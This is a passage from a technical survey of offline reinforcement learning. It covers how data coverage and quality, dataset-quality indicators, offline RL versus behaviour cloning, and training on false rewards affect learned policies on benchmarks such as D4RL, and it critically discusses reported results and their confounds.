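In Brooklyn and Shenzhen, the learner trained on data from the medium source earned more than the one trained on data from the high source. The evidence is stronger for Shenzhen, where the difference of 1.9 exceeds the reported standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.9. In San Francisco, the two learners earned nearly the same amount.

Schmidt and colleagues attribute the result to the wider range of actions in the medium data. Comparing the high and greedy sources supports this explanation, because the two earned similar profits but the learner did better with the more varied data in all three cities. Quality still mattered, since data from the fully trained agent had a narrower spread than the high source's data but produced the most profitable learner in every city.

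Part of the medium source's advantage could come from denoising, because the policy draws its actions from a broad probability distribution early in training. The study does not include a clone of each source to test this. The researchers also adjusted CQL's settings separately for some datasets to stabilise training, so the data were not the only difference.

### Quality, coverage and quantity as levers

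More data usually also means more coverage, so quantity is another possible confounder. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) varied quantity by training on nested random subsets of the trajectories. They also trained the value estimates and the policy on different amounts of data. If performance improves only when the policy gets more data, for example, the policy is the limiting factor.

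This experiment took 7,744 training runs on eight tasks. The method for turning value estimates into a policy often mattered more than the method for learning the values. Weighted cloning, which IQL normally uses to derive its policy, usually did worse than directly seeking actions with high estimated values while staying near the data. The difference was especially large on two datasets collected by agents that explored without trying to solve the task. Weighted cloning can only imitate or average recorded actions, so it could not make full use of these broad but poor data.

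Weighted cloning has a problem similar to trajectory weighting's. A handful of transitions can dominate training, because a transition with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². Park and colleagues saw severe overfitting when the dataset was small and the weighting was strong.

To compare coverage with quality, the researchers added different amounts of noise to expert policies for two tasks: guiding a four-legged robot through a maze and manipulating a pen with a robotic hand. IQL generally performed better as the noise widened coverage, even though the recorded actions became worse. The researchers recommend prioritizing coverage over quality, particularly around the states that a good policy is likely to visit, whereas SACo would count distant, useless states equally.

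Park and colleagues also let offline-trained policies continue learning online and compared their actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the policies improved only in the states they reached themselves, while their errors in the recorded states hardly changed. This suggests that coverage helped because the policies had already learned what they could from the offline data about familiar states and were still weak in unfamiliar ones.

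Adding noise increases coverage but also lowers data quality, so the experiment measures the net effect of both changes. The gains may also be overstated, because the researchers chose the best policy-extraction setting for every combination of data by testing in the environment.

### Judging a dataset before training

Someone with several datasets would like to know which one is worth using before training anything. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two simple indicators. The first compares the best recorded return with the mean:

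estimated return improvement = (best return − mean return) / mean return

With a best return of 100, the first indicator is 4 if the mean return is 20 and 0.25 if the mean is 80. The second indicator measures how random the source's actions were by fitting a model to the recorded actions and averaging the standard deviations it predicts. A combined indicator ranks the datasets on both and gives the ranking on the first indicator twice the weight of the ranking on the second.

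The researchers tested the indicators on 28 datasets, using published results to measure how much offline algorithms had improved on each dataset's mean. The table gives each indicator's rank correlation with this improvement, where 1 means that both put the datasets in the same order.

| Datasets | Return improvement | Action randomness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 from a simulated industrial plant | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
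| 12 from simulated robots | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Adding randomness to the actions helped with the robots but hurt with the industrial data. Some of the policies that produced the industrial data were so bad that random actions improved them, which left the learner less room to do better. Swazinna and colleagues also tried to measure state coverage from the lowest and highest values of each state variable, but found no correlation with performance.

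The correlations for return improvement are high partly because both the indicator and the true improvement divide by the dataset's mean, so a dataset with a very low mean tends to score high on both. The indicator may still be useful for choosing a dataset, but the correlations are weaker evidence that the best trajectory determines what a learner can achieve.

Asadulaev, Karray and Takac (2025), in *Expert or Not?*, introduced a more elaborate measure in October 2025, the *Bellman-Wasserstein distance*. They first train a network Q to estimate the value of actions under the source policy. They then compare each recorded action a with random actions a′ in the same state, at a cost of

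Q(s, a′) − (squared distance between a and a′)

*Optimal transport*, a mathematical method for matching two distributions with the least average mismatch, pairs the recorded actions with the random ones. The distance is that minimum average mismatch, with a smoothing term that makes it easier to compute. The calculation takes about ten minutes on an older graphics card, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a full policy.

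Asadulaev and colleagues compared the measure with the average score of seven offline algorithms on simulated robots. It had the highest correlation with that score of the measures they tested. But it ranked the standard datasets for each robot in the same order as the mean reward per step, which requires no training.

The formula may explain this. The robots have at most six action components, normally between −1 and 1, so the squared distance is at most a few dozen. The Bellman-Wasserstein distance for expert data ranged from 391 to 1,186, so most of it must come from the value estimates. A larger difference between recorded and random actions lowers the result, although the researchers interpret a high result as a sign of good data. The measure also predicts the learner's final score, which can be high because the source policy was already good.

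Both the new measure and the mean reward were inaccurate for the same pair of hopping-robot datasets. The medium dataset comes from one partly trained policy, and the medium-replay dataset contains the data an agent collected while training up to that level.

| Hopping robot | Mean reward | Bellman-Wasserstein distance | Average learner score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 3.10 | 306 | 62.2 |
| Medium-replay | 2.38 | 238 | 75.9 |

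The replay data were worse by both measures, but learners trained on them did better, which is consistent with their wider coverage helping. For the other two robots, learners trained on the medium data did better, so a training history does not always make up for lower quality.

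## When noisier data help: offline reinforcement learning against imitation

The taxi fleet and hopping robot examples showed that a learner can do better with data from a worse source. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, by Aviral Kumar, Joey Hong, Anikait Singh and Sergey Levine, goes further with its central claim that a value-based method trained on noisy, imperfect data can beat a clone trained on the same amount of expert data, especially on long tasks.

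### Critical states

In many tasks, most mistakes do little harm. A robot arm can approach an object from many directions, but it has to be precise when grasping it. Kumar, Hong and colleagues call the few states where precision matters *critical states*. They define a state as non-critical if it has a large set of good actions, each worth at most ε/H less than the best one, while all other actions are worse by a clear margin. Here ε is a small tolerance and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. A discount factor γ of 0.95 gives H = 20.

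A simple example is a corridor where every action moves the agent forward, except at one door. At the door, the source takes the right action 20% of the time and otherwise takes the wrong one, which ends the run without a reward. A clone that samples the source's actions also passes 20% of the time, and a clone that always takes the most common action never passes. As in the synthetic environments, imitation cannot remove this kind of noise. A value-based learner can always pass, because it can learn a higher value for the action that leads to the reward.

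Filtered BC would also solve this task, since one run in five succeeds. Now suppose the corridor has five such doors and the recorded runs start at different points along it. Of 10,000 runs that start before the first door, about 2,000 get through that door but only about 3 get through all five. Filtered BC has to learn how to pass the first door from those 3 runs. A value-based learner can use all 2,000, because it can estimate the value of the states behind the door from runs that started further along.

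### Measuring the distance between the data and the optimal policy

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, describe a dataset by its *concentrability coefficient*, C\*. It is the smallest number for which

d\*(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C\* for every state s and action a

where d\*(s, a) is the share of its time that the optimal policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and μ(s, a) is the share of the data made up of that pair. If the data come from the optimal policy itself, C\* is 1. If the data lack something that the optimal policy does, C\* is infinite.

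In a ten-step corridor with one door at the end, ignoring the discount, the optimal policy spends a tenth of its time taking the right action at the door, so d\* = 0.1 for that state-action pair. The pair's share of the data is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which gives a ratio of 5. If the source chooses equally among four actions everywhere else, and the optimal policy always picks the same one of them, the ratio in those states is 4. C\* is the largest ratio, so it is 5.

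C\* would still be 4 if this source always passed the door and was therefore optimal, because C\* counts harmless deviations as well as harmful ones. Computing C\* also requires the optimal policy, which TQ and SACo do not, so it is more useful for proofs than for choosing a dataset.

To learn from such data, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a pessimistic rule. In a problem with a single state, the rule gives each action the score

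average reward − √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2n) )

and picks the action with the highest score. |A| is the number of actions, n is how often the data contain this action, and δ is the accepted risk of a misleading estimate. The table applies the rule to 100 recorded attempts at the door, with δ = 0.01 and a third action that succeeded by luck on its only try.

| Action at the door | Tries | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
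|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | 20 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Wrong action | 79 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Third action | 1 | 1 | 1.79 | −0.79 |

A learner that looked only at the averages could not tell the first action from the third.

When the source is good, though, plain imitation learns faster. If the source takes the right action 80% of the time, C\* is 1.25. After N = 50 tries, Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound on the expected loss from copying the most common action is about 0.00001. The corresponding figure for the pessimistic rule, √(C\*/N) without its constants, is about 0.16. Above C\* = 2, the right action may no longer be the most common one, and copying can then fail however much data there are, while the pessimistic rule continues to improve with more data.

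### What the bounds support

Kumar, Hong and colleagues extend this comparison to tasks with many steps. Their pessimistic learner subtracts a similar penalty from the reward each time it updates a value. The *shortfall* is the optimal policy's performance minus the learned policy's, averaged over possible datasets. The two bounds are

BC: shortfall ≲ (C\* − 1)H/2 + |S|Hι/N

Pessimistic learner: shortfall ≲ √(C\*|S|Hι/N) + C\*|S|Hι/N

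where |S| is the number of states, N is the number of recorded transitions, ι stands for logarithmic factors, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

The first term for BC reflects the source's own mistakes, and more data cannot reduce it. Both terms for the pessimistic learner shrink towards zero as N grows. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses 50 states, H = 20 and a million transitions.

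| C\* | Bound for BC | Bound for the pessimistic learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 1.01 | 0.101 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.076 |

The proofs assume a finite number of states and a return of at most 1 per run, as in a task with a single reward for success. The shortfall therefore cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 40 is uninformative. The bounds also describe the worst case, so a higher bound for BC does not mean that BC will do worse on a given task.

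With perfect expert data, the pessimistic learner has no advantage. Kumar, Hong and colleagues prove that for C\* = 1, no method can guarantee a shortfall much below |S|H/N, and BC already achieves roughly this bound. The remaining shortfall comes from states missing from the data, where neither method can learn the right action.

They then look for an advantage on nearly perfect data, for tasks with about one critical state per run. In this setting they prove that a constrained offline learner has a shortfall no worse than BC's, up to constants. The proof requires C\* to be within about 1/N of 1, so the whole dataset can contain only about one action that the optimal policy would never take. But it also requires several samples of every action in every state, and a real dataset could hardly meet both requirements.

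The result for noisy data rests on a different coverage condition. For some number b, every state-action pair on which the optimal policy spends at least b/H of its time must make up at least b of the data. The bound for the pessimistic learner is then

√(Hι/(bN)) + Hι/(bN) + √(bι) + C\*|S|ι/N

Setting b to about √H/N, the researchers obtain a shortfall that grows with √H, while the shortfall for a clone of expert data grows with H. They conclude that noisy data can be better on long tasks. However, with this b the second term is at least √H, which is more than the largest possible return and does not shrink with more data. In the example above, a larger b of 0.0045 gives a usable bound of about 0.14, but the bound for BC on expert data is 0.001. The formulas compare how the two bounds grow with the horizon but do not prove that noisy data beat expert data, so that claim depends on the experiments.

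### Expert data against noisy-expert data

The first experiments by Kumar, Hong and colleagues used 10 × 10 grids with lava, in which the agent moved in an unintended direction 10% of the time. BC did best on data from the optimal policy. When the recorded runs started from different places than the test runs, offline methods did much better than BC, even though the policy that produced the data still acted optimally in every state. Offline methods also began to outperform BC as the share of random data grew.

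The clearest evidence comes from a simulated robot arm that uses camera images to open a drawer and grasp an object inside it. In two harder versions, the arm first has to close another drawer or move an object out of the way. A hand-written program supplied 5,000 expert runs per task, after the researchers discarded its failures. A noisy version of the program supplied another 5,000. The noisy version succeeded with the drawers about 40% to 50% of the time and with grasping about 70%. If these steps are independent, it completed the simplest task in roughly 30% of its runs.

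| Task | BC, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move object, open and grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

CQL gained far more from noisy data than from tuning. One likely reason is that every expert run succeeded, so the rewards contained almost no information about which actions to avoid. The noisy runs included failures and covered more of the states that a slightly wrong movement leads to.

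However, the baseline is weak. The clone succeeded in at most a third of its attempts, even though all 5,000 of its training runs succeeded. The comparison also lacks a clone trained on only the successful noisy runs. That clone would have seen some of the same wider range of states, and without it the experiment cannot separate the benefit of broader data from the benefit of learning values.

On expert data, CQL needed careful tuning. The untuned version beat BC on only one of 11 datasets from the robot arm, a four-legged robot in a maze and a robotic hand. The researchers tuned it without running policies in the environment. If the value estimates kept falling during training, they took this as a sign of overfitting, randomly switched off 40% of the value network's units at each update, and chose a policy from soon after the estimates peaked. If the estimates levelled off, they suspected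 underfitting and added a term that helps the network represent more detail.

After tuning, CQL had a higher average score than BC on 8 of the 11 datasets, but its advantage was clear only on the robot-arm tasks. The comparison favored BC, because its scores are the best found by testing in the environment during training. This makes CQL's lead more convincing than many of the Atari results discussed earlier.

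The researchers also used seven Atari games. The expert data were the last million transitions of a DQN agent's training. The noisy-expert data combined half a million of those transitions with half a million from early in training. The last column shows scores for a one-step method, which improves on the source only once. All scores are normalised.

| Game | BC, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data | One-step method, noisy-expert data |
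|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 109.8 | 105.8 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Breakout | 75.6 | 94.8 | 86.9 | 26.0 |
| Asterix | 41.1 | 80.2 | 157.5 | 29.8 |
| Space Invaders | 40.9 | 54.2 | 63.7 | 31.5 |
| Q\*bert | 121.5 | 98.5 | 88.7 | 106.1 |
| Enduro | 78.7 | 127.0 | 149.0 | 68.6 |
| Seaquest | 63.2 | 85.3 | 125.0 | 22.5 |

CQL trained on noisy data beat the policy cloned from expert data on five games, although the difference on Breakout is within the reported spread. It beat CQL trained on expert data on four. Replacing half of the expert data with poor early play therefore helped on some games and hurt on others. Early play also comes from many successive policies, so its variety may have mattered more than its noise.

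### Where imitation holds up better

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared CQL and BC with Decision Transformer (DT). Like BC, DT is trained by supervised learning and doesn't estimate the values of actions, but it also takes as input the sum of rewards still to come in the recorded run. At test time, the user sets this input to a high value, and DT predicts the actions that went with high returns in the data.

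As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of network without the extra input on two robot-arm tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can. When the training data mixed good and bad machine-generated runs, with rewards only for success, adding the input raised the success rate from 78% to 96% for the cube and from 49% to 93% for the can. It made almost no difference on demonstrations by one skilled person, because those runs all earned the same reward and the input gave no information about which were better.

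Bhargava and colleagues varied data quality by sorting the D4RL runs of three simulated robots by return and training on growing shares of the best ones. CQL peaked with about 5% of the data, while DT needed about 20%. On the datasets recorded during training, adding lower-return runs past those peaks sometimes made CQL worse but never hurt DT. BC did best with the top 20% to 40% and got much worse as more runs were added.

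In another test, they doubled each dataset with data from random actions. Performance fell by less than 10% on average for CQL and DT, and by more for BC. But CQL's results varied widely. On the skilled demonstrations, its success rate at lifting the cube fell from 93% to nearly zero. At moving the can, its success rate almost doubled from 38%. Random data thus helped CQL in some cases where it had been doing badly, as Kumar, Hong and colleagues would expect, but the effect was hard to predict.

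The random data came either from random behaviour at the start of the task or from single random actions at points along a trained agent's route. If noisy data help because they contain the outcomes of mistakes near a good route, the second kind should be more useful. The two kinds did not produce significantly different results.

Results on longer tasks were also mixed. The next table lists the tasks in order of length and shows success rates after training on 200 demonstrations per task by a skilled person.

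| Task | BC | DT | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Move a can | 95% | 96% | 38% |
| Square | 79% | 53% | 5% |
| Transport | 29% | 1% | 0% |

BC held up best as the tasks became longer. This is consistent with the bounds, which give offline learning no advantage on purely expert data, and it shows that long tasks alone are not a reason to prefer offline learning. When the researchers added an equal amount of random data, DT did best, BC did poorly and CQL improved on its earlier results.

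### Rewards that come late

Kumar, Hong and colleagues list sparse rewards among the conditions that favour offline reinforcement learning. Bhargava and colleagues tested the effect of sparse rewards on the D4RL datasets by moving all of each run's rewards to its last step, without changing the recorded states and actions.

| Method | Rewards at every step | Total reward at the last step |
|---|---|---|
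| CQL | 83.6 | 40.8 |
| DT | 77.5 | 76.6 |
| BC, which ignores rewards | 38.7 | 38.7 |

CQL's score fell by half, to about the level of BC. But this test is unusually hard on value-based methods, because Q-learning assumes that a reward depends only on the current state and action. After the change, the final reward depends on everything that happened before, so two runs that end the same way can receive very different rewards.

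The outcome was different in a maze task whose sparse rewards satisfy the assumption. CQL's score fell from 49.6 with frequent rewards to 19.9 with sparse ones, while DT's fell from 27.9 to 6.7. The researchers attribute CQL's lead in mazes to stitching, which DT cannot do because it relies on the returns of whole runs.

Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) tested another form of sparse reward in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They trained DT, CQL and IQL on four D4RL datasets for a four-legged walking robot. In the sparse version, the best quarter of runs in each dataset received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0. Each cell gives the score with frequent rewards, then with sparse rewards.

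| Dataset | DT | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 88.0 / 87.9 | 99.5 / 91.6 | 95.5 / 84.5 |
| Medium-replay | 88.1 / 66.3 | 93.0 / 72.0 | 97.5 / 42.1 |
| Medium-expert | 90.2 / 120.6 | 107.0 / 103.4 | 124.2 / 86.0 |
| Expert | 122.5 / 119.3 | 122.0 / 120.5 | 125.2 / 120.6 |

CQL lost about 8% on average, far less than in the D4RL test by Bhargava and colleagues. IQL lost about 25%, so the effect of sparse rewards differs widely even among value-based methods. DT's score rose by 30 points on the medium-expert data, probably because the new rewards filtered the data by marking the best quarter of a dataset that was about half expert data. Caunhye and Jeewa did not include BC, so their results cannot show whether sparse rewards favour value-based learning over plain imitation.

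## Wrong rewards as a control: gains that do not come from reward

Most of the experiments so far changed the behaviour in the data. To check whether an improvement comes from the rewards, researchers can instead keep the behaviour and replace the true rewards with false ones. If the learner still beats the policy that produced the data, it has done so without the correct rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on dozens of datasets, with about 16,000 agents trained in all.

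### Training on false rewards, scoring on true ones

Li and colleagues made three false versions of each dataset:

- Zero: every transition has a reward of 0.
- Random: every transition gets a random number between 0 and 1.
- Negated: every true reward has its sign reversed.

They trained five algorithms on these versions and scored the resulting policies on the true reward. The algorithms were CQL, IQL, Decision Transformer (DT), ATAC and PSPI. The last two are pessimistic by design. Both train the value network to give the learner's own actions the lowest values that still fit the data.

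The table shows ATAC's results on some of the D4RL datasets for simulated robots. Scores are expert-normalised and averaged over ten training runs.

| Dataset | Source | Clone | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
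| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half cheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Half cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the medium hopper data, policies trained on each kind of false reward scored more than twice as high as the source and beat those trained on the true rewards. The strangest result came from negating the true reward, which gives the robot one point per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Negating it makes an early fall the best outcome, yet the robot stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average.

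Episode lengths help explain the gain. The source's episodes lasted 457 steps on average, and it scored 9.7 points per 100 steps. With zero rewards, ATAC's episodes lasted 1,000 steps and it scored 9.4 points per 100, so it hopped no better than the source but hardly ever fell. True rewards improved its hopping to 10.5 points per 100 steps, but the final scores don't show this because its episodes lasted only 808 steps.

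The half cheetah cannot fall, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps. On this task, training with false rewards gave roughly the clone's score on the medium data and a much lower score than the source's on the medium-expert data. ATAC's score of 91.5 with true rewards is therefore good evidence that it used those rewards.

### How staying in the data can earn reward

A pessimistic learner avoids paths that would leave the data several steps later, because value updates pass its penalties back to earlier states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the learner does this even if those paths might be valuable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) likewise describes pessimism as encouraging a policy to stay within the data distribution.

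Li and colleagues call this tendency a *survival instinct*. Behaviour cloning lacks it because a clone copies common actions even if the recording stops right after them. Whether the tendency helps depends on why recordings stop. A hopper recording stops early when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within the data also keeps the robot upright.

For example, suppose a robot has two actions. "Step" earns 1 and returns it to the same state, while "lunge" earns 0 and makes it fall, which ends the recording. The source policy lunges 60% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the source's expected return is 0.625, while stepping forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A clone that samples its actions also earns 0.625, and one that always takes the source's most common action falls immediately and earns 0.

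Suppose a pessimistic learner gives the unrecorded state after a fall a value of −20, twice as bad as receiving −1 forever. Li and colleagues' settings for ATAC and PSPI allow values this low. A lunge is then worth its own reward plus 0.9 × (−20). The last column shows what happens if the data instead mark the fall as an ordinary end of the episode, so that the value after it is 0.

| Rewards in the data | Step forever | Lunge, fall unrecorded | Lunge, fall marked as an end |
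|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | −18 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −18 | 0 |
| Random, 0.5 on average | 5 | −17.5 | 0.5 |
| Negated | −10 | −18 | 0 |

If the data do not record the fall, the learner keeps stepping forever under all four kinds of reward and earns the full 10 points of true reward. If the data mark the fall as the end of the episode, zero rewards give the learner no reason to step, and negated rewards make it lunge.

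For this reason, when Li and colleagues used false rewards, they removed the final transitions in which the hopper or walker fell. The data then differed from the original in two ways, so they also trained on true rewards with those transitions removed. With true rewards, the removal raised ATAC's score on the random hopper data from 5.6 to 18.8, close to the 22.6 it reached with zero rewards, so most of the apparent advantage of zero rewards there came from removing the falls.

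The example no longer works if the data contain another way to survive. Suppose the robot can also stand still, which earns 0 and returns it to the same state. There is then no reason to prefer stepping under zero rewards, and negated rewards favour standing still, worth 0, over stepping, worth −10.

### Conditions on the data

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from false rewards if the data meet two main conditions. First, the data must cover everything that some optimal policy does. Second, the data must have a *positive bias*: among policies that stay within the data, any policy that does best on the false rewards must also be nearly optimal on the true ones. They give three situations in which this holds:

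- The false rewards rank the policies that stay within the data in the same order as the true rewards.
- An optimal policy collected the data, so staying within the data means copying it.
- The data have a *length bias*, meaning that policies that stay within the data for longer are closer to optimal.

People who collect data can create a length bias by stopping each run before it goes badly. If every recorded reward is within ε′ of the maximum, a policy that stays within the data has a return at most ε′/(1 − γ) below the optimum. With ε′ = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the gap is at most 5, and the highest possible return is 100.

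The policy that produced the data can be poor, like the robot that usually lunges. Conversely, an expert can remove the bias by occasionally taking a bad action that doesn't end the run, even though a clone of that expert would do well.

### Which datasets and algorithms show the effect

Length bias was strong in most of the hopper and walker datasets, but weaker in the medium-replay ones, which contain data from many policies and so show more ways to survive. True rewards mattered more on those datasets, but false rewards still gave large gains. On the hopper's medium-replay data, ATAC gained 86.5 points over its source with true rewards and between 33.1 and 62.2 points with false ones, which is 38% to 72% of the gain with true rewards.

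These results qualify Park and colleagues' advice to favour coverage over quality. Broad data allow a better policy if the rewards are right, but they also make the learner depend more on correct rewards.

The choice of algorithm mattered too. On the walker's medium data, the source scored 62.0 and the clone 68.1.

| Algorithm | True rewards | True rewards, falls removed | Zero | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
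| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| DT | 76.6 | not tested | 75.7 | 75.5 |

CQL collapsed with zero rewards, but it also collapsed with true rewards once the falls were removed from the data, so false rewards are probably not the main cause. Li and colleagues suspect that CQL's value estimates become unstable when the data has no marked episode endings. On the half cheetah's medium data, where they removed nothing, CQL trained with each of the three false rewards scored about the same as the clone.

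IQL with zero rewards should behave like behaviour cloning, because if every value is zero, every recorded action gets the same weight. DT's scores hardly changed, probably because it predicts actions rather than maximising returns.

The true rewards still influenced the false-reward runs, which is a weakness of the study. For every algorithm except DT, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and type of reward, and chose the one with the best true score. They then trained ten new agents with that setting. This avoids reporting a lucky run, but the choice of setting still relied on information that a learner with only false rewards would not have.

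The same study also tested 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. For each task, a hand-written program supplied 10 clean runs and 100 runs with random errors in the actions. The test used new goals, so the clone is the only fair baseline. On peg insertion, the clone succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with true rewards and 83% to 92% with false ones. On drawer opening, the clone reached 88%, while ATAC reached 72% with true rewards and 35% to 69% with false ones.

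The researchers had modified these environments so that a success ended the run and marked the goal as a final state, while failed runs stopped after 500 steps. A pessimistic learner treats reaching the marked goal as staying within the data forever. Without these changes, successful and failed runs would have had the same length, and the data would generally have had no positive bias. Whether false rewards work can therefore depend on how the data records the end of a run.

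### Other tests of false rewards

*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) reported much weaker results from TD3+BC trained with constant rewards and with random rewards between −1 and 1. These runs were baselines for a method that learns rewards from rankings.

| Dataset | Clone | True rewards | Constant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 30.0 | 59.3 | 36.5 | 49.0 |
| Walker, medium | 11.4 | 83.8 | 50.1 | 43.9 |
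| Half cheetah, medium | 36.6 | 48.2 | 26.8 | 17.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 111.5 | 110.2 | 95.1 | 14.1 |
| Walker, expert | 56.0 | 110.3 | 14.1 | 37.1 |
| Half cheetah, expert | 105.2 | 96.2 | 10.9 | 13.5 |

Agents trained on false rewards scored higher than the clone on the medium hopper and walker data, but this clone was unusually weak. Li and colleagues' clone scored 53.3 on the same hopper data and 68.1 on the same walker data. Only the hopper agent trained on random rewards beat its source mean (44.3 for hopper, 62.0 for walker), and its lead was smaller than the spread between training runs.

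The failures on expert data are a clearer disagreement, since ATAC kept its expert-level scores there. One likely reason is that TD3+BC divides its value term by the average size of the value estimates. If false rewards produce small, meaningless estimates, the division can enlarge them enough to pull the policy away from the expert's actions. The benefit of false rewards thus depends on how an algorithm is made conservative.

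Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) accepted the original finding in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They study how to learn rewards from human preferences, and a benchmark on which false rewards work well is no use for judging whether a learned reward is good, so they built new datasets for evaluating learned rewards.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) and its early version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), had reported the same problem with D4RL. Both replaced all rewards with zero or with the dataset's average reward. The published scores come from advantage-weighted regression, which, like IQL, clones actions with extra weight on the better ones. On the medium hopper data, the return was 1,152 with true rewards and 1,193 with the average reward.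 In the larger of two mazes, using the average reward lowered the return from 135 to 31, because the recorded agent had travelled between random goals and its behaviour did not indicate the goal used in the test.

Shin and colleagues also conclude that expert data make rewards unnecessary, but some of their evidence is weak. With true rewards, their half cheetah agent scored 4,096 when trained on medium data and only 468 when trained on expert data. When the average reward replaced the true ones in the expert data, the agent scored 511, so the two expert-data scores are close only because both runs failed.

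### Using false rewards beside a clone

A learner that outperforms the policy that produced its data, or even a good clone of that policy, may have benefited only from staying within the data. Training the learner on wrong rewards helps measure that benefit. This control is most useful where episodes can end early, because a learner may then score higher just by surviving longer. In the synthetic environments of Pleiss and colleagues, every episode lasts 100 steps, so longer survival cannot explain IQL's gain.

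The apparent benefit of true rewards depends on which false rewards they are compared with. On the half cheetah's medium-expert data, CQL scored 75.2 with true rewards, 81.2 with zero rewards and 42.4 with negated ones. True rewards therefore appear to add 33 points over negated rewards but nothing over zero rewards. Zero rewards are the more neutral comparison, because negated rewards train the policy toward low true returns. For IQL and similar methods, however, a zero-reward run mostly reproduces behavior cloning, and random rewards provide a more informative test.

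For a fair comparison, both runs should also handle episode endings and choose settings in the same way. Even then, similar final scores do not prove that the true rewards had no effect, as the hopper's better score per step showed.

Li and colleagues suggest using false-reward results to measure a dataset's positive bias:

estimated bias = optimal return / (optimal return − worst false-reward return)

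The estimate is infinite if even the worst run trained with false rewards reaches the optimum. If a score of 100 counts as optimal, the estimate with ATAC is 11.8 for the hopper's medium data and 1.7 for the half cheetah's medium data. The estimate also depends on the algorithm. For the hopper's expert data, it is infinite with ATAC and 1.01 with CQL.

### Making use of the effect

Li and colleagues see the effect as an opportunity as well as a problem for benchmarks, because good rewards are often hard to define and a carefully selected dataset could guide a learner whose rewards are imperfect. Yu, Kumar and colleagues had already found, in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), that giving unlabelled data zero rewards often works well when some other data have true rewards.

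The effect may also help with safety, because a learner could avoid harmful behaviour without seeing examples of it. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated navigation tasks by deleting every transition that broke a safety rule and then running ordinary offline algorithms. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the allowed cost on 9 tasks, while the best specialised safety method for each task, which had the full data, did so on 7. ATAC failed badly on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, where most of the specialised methods also exceeded the limit.

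The same tendency can preserve unwanted behaviour. If the recorded decisions contain a social bias, a pessimistic learner may reproduce it, and changing the rewards may not correct it.

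## Fixed quality labels in benchmarks: D4RL and NeoRL

Most of the false-reward results come from D4RL, a benchmark in which each dataset has one of a few fixed quality labels, such as random, medium or expert. Researchers download the data instead of training a source policy themselves, and compare their scores with those in earlier papers. This makes it easy to compare algorithms, but much harder to measure how one algorithm's performance changes as the source policy gets worse.

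### From three test conditions to a benchmark

The labels go back to an experiment by Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. For each of four simulated robots, they recorded a million transitions each from a policy that acted at random and two agents trained online with SAC (soft actor-critic). They stopped training one agent at a mediocre return and trained the other until its return levelled off.

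The researchers wanted to know whether a single algorithm could handle all three kinds of data. Their algorithm, BEAR, can choose any action that the source takes with more than a small probability, and it doesn't have to match how often the source takes it. If a source picks each of four actions equally often, BEAR can always take the best one, whereas a learner that has to match the source's frequencies also acts at random.

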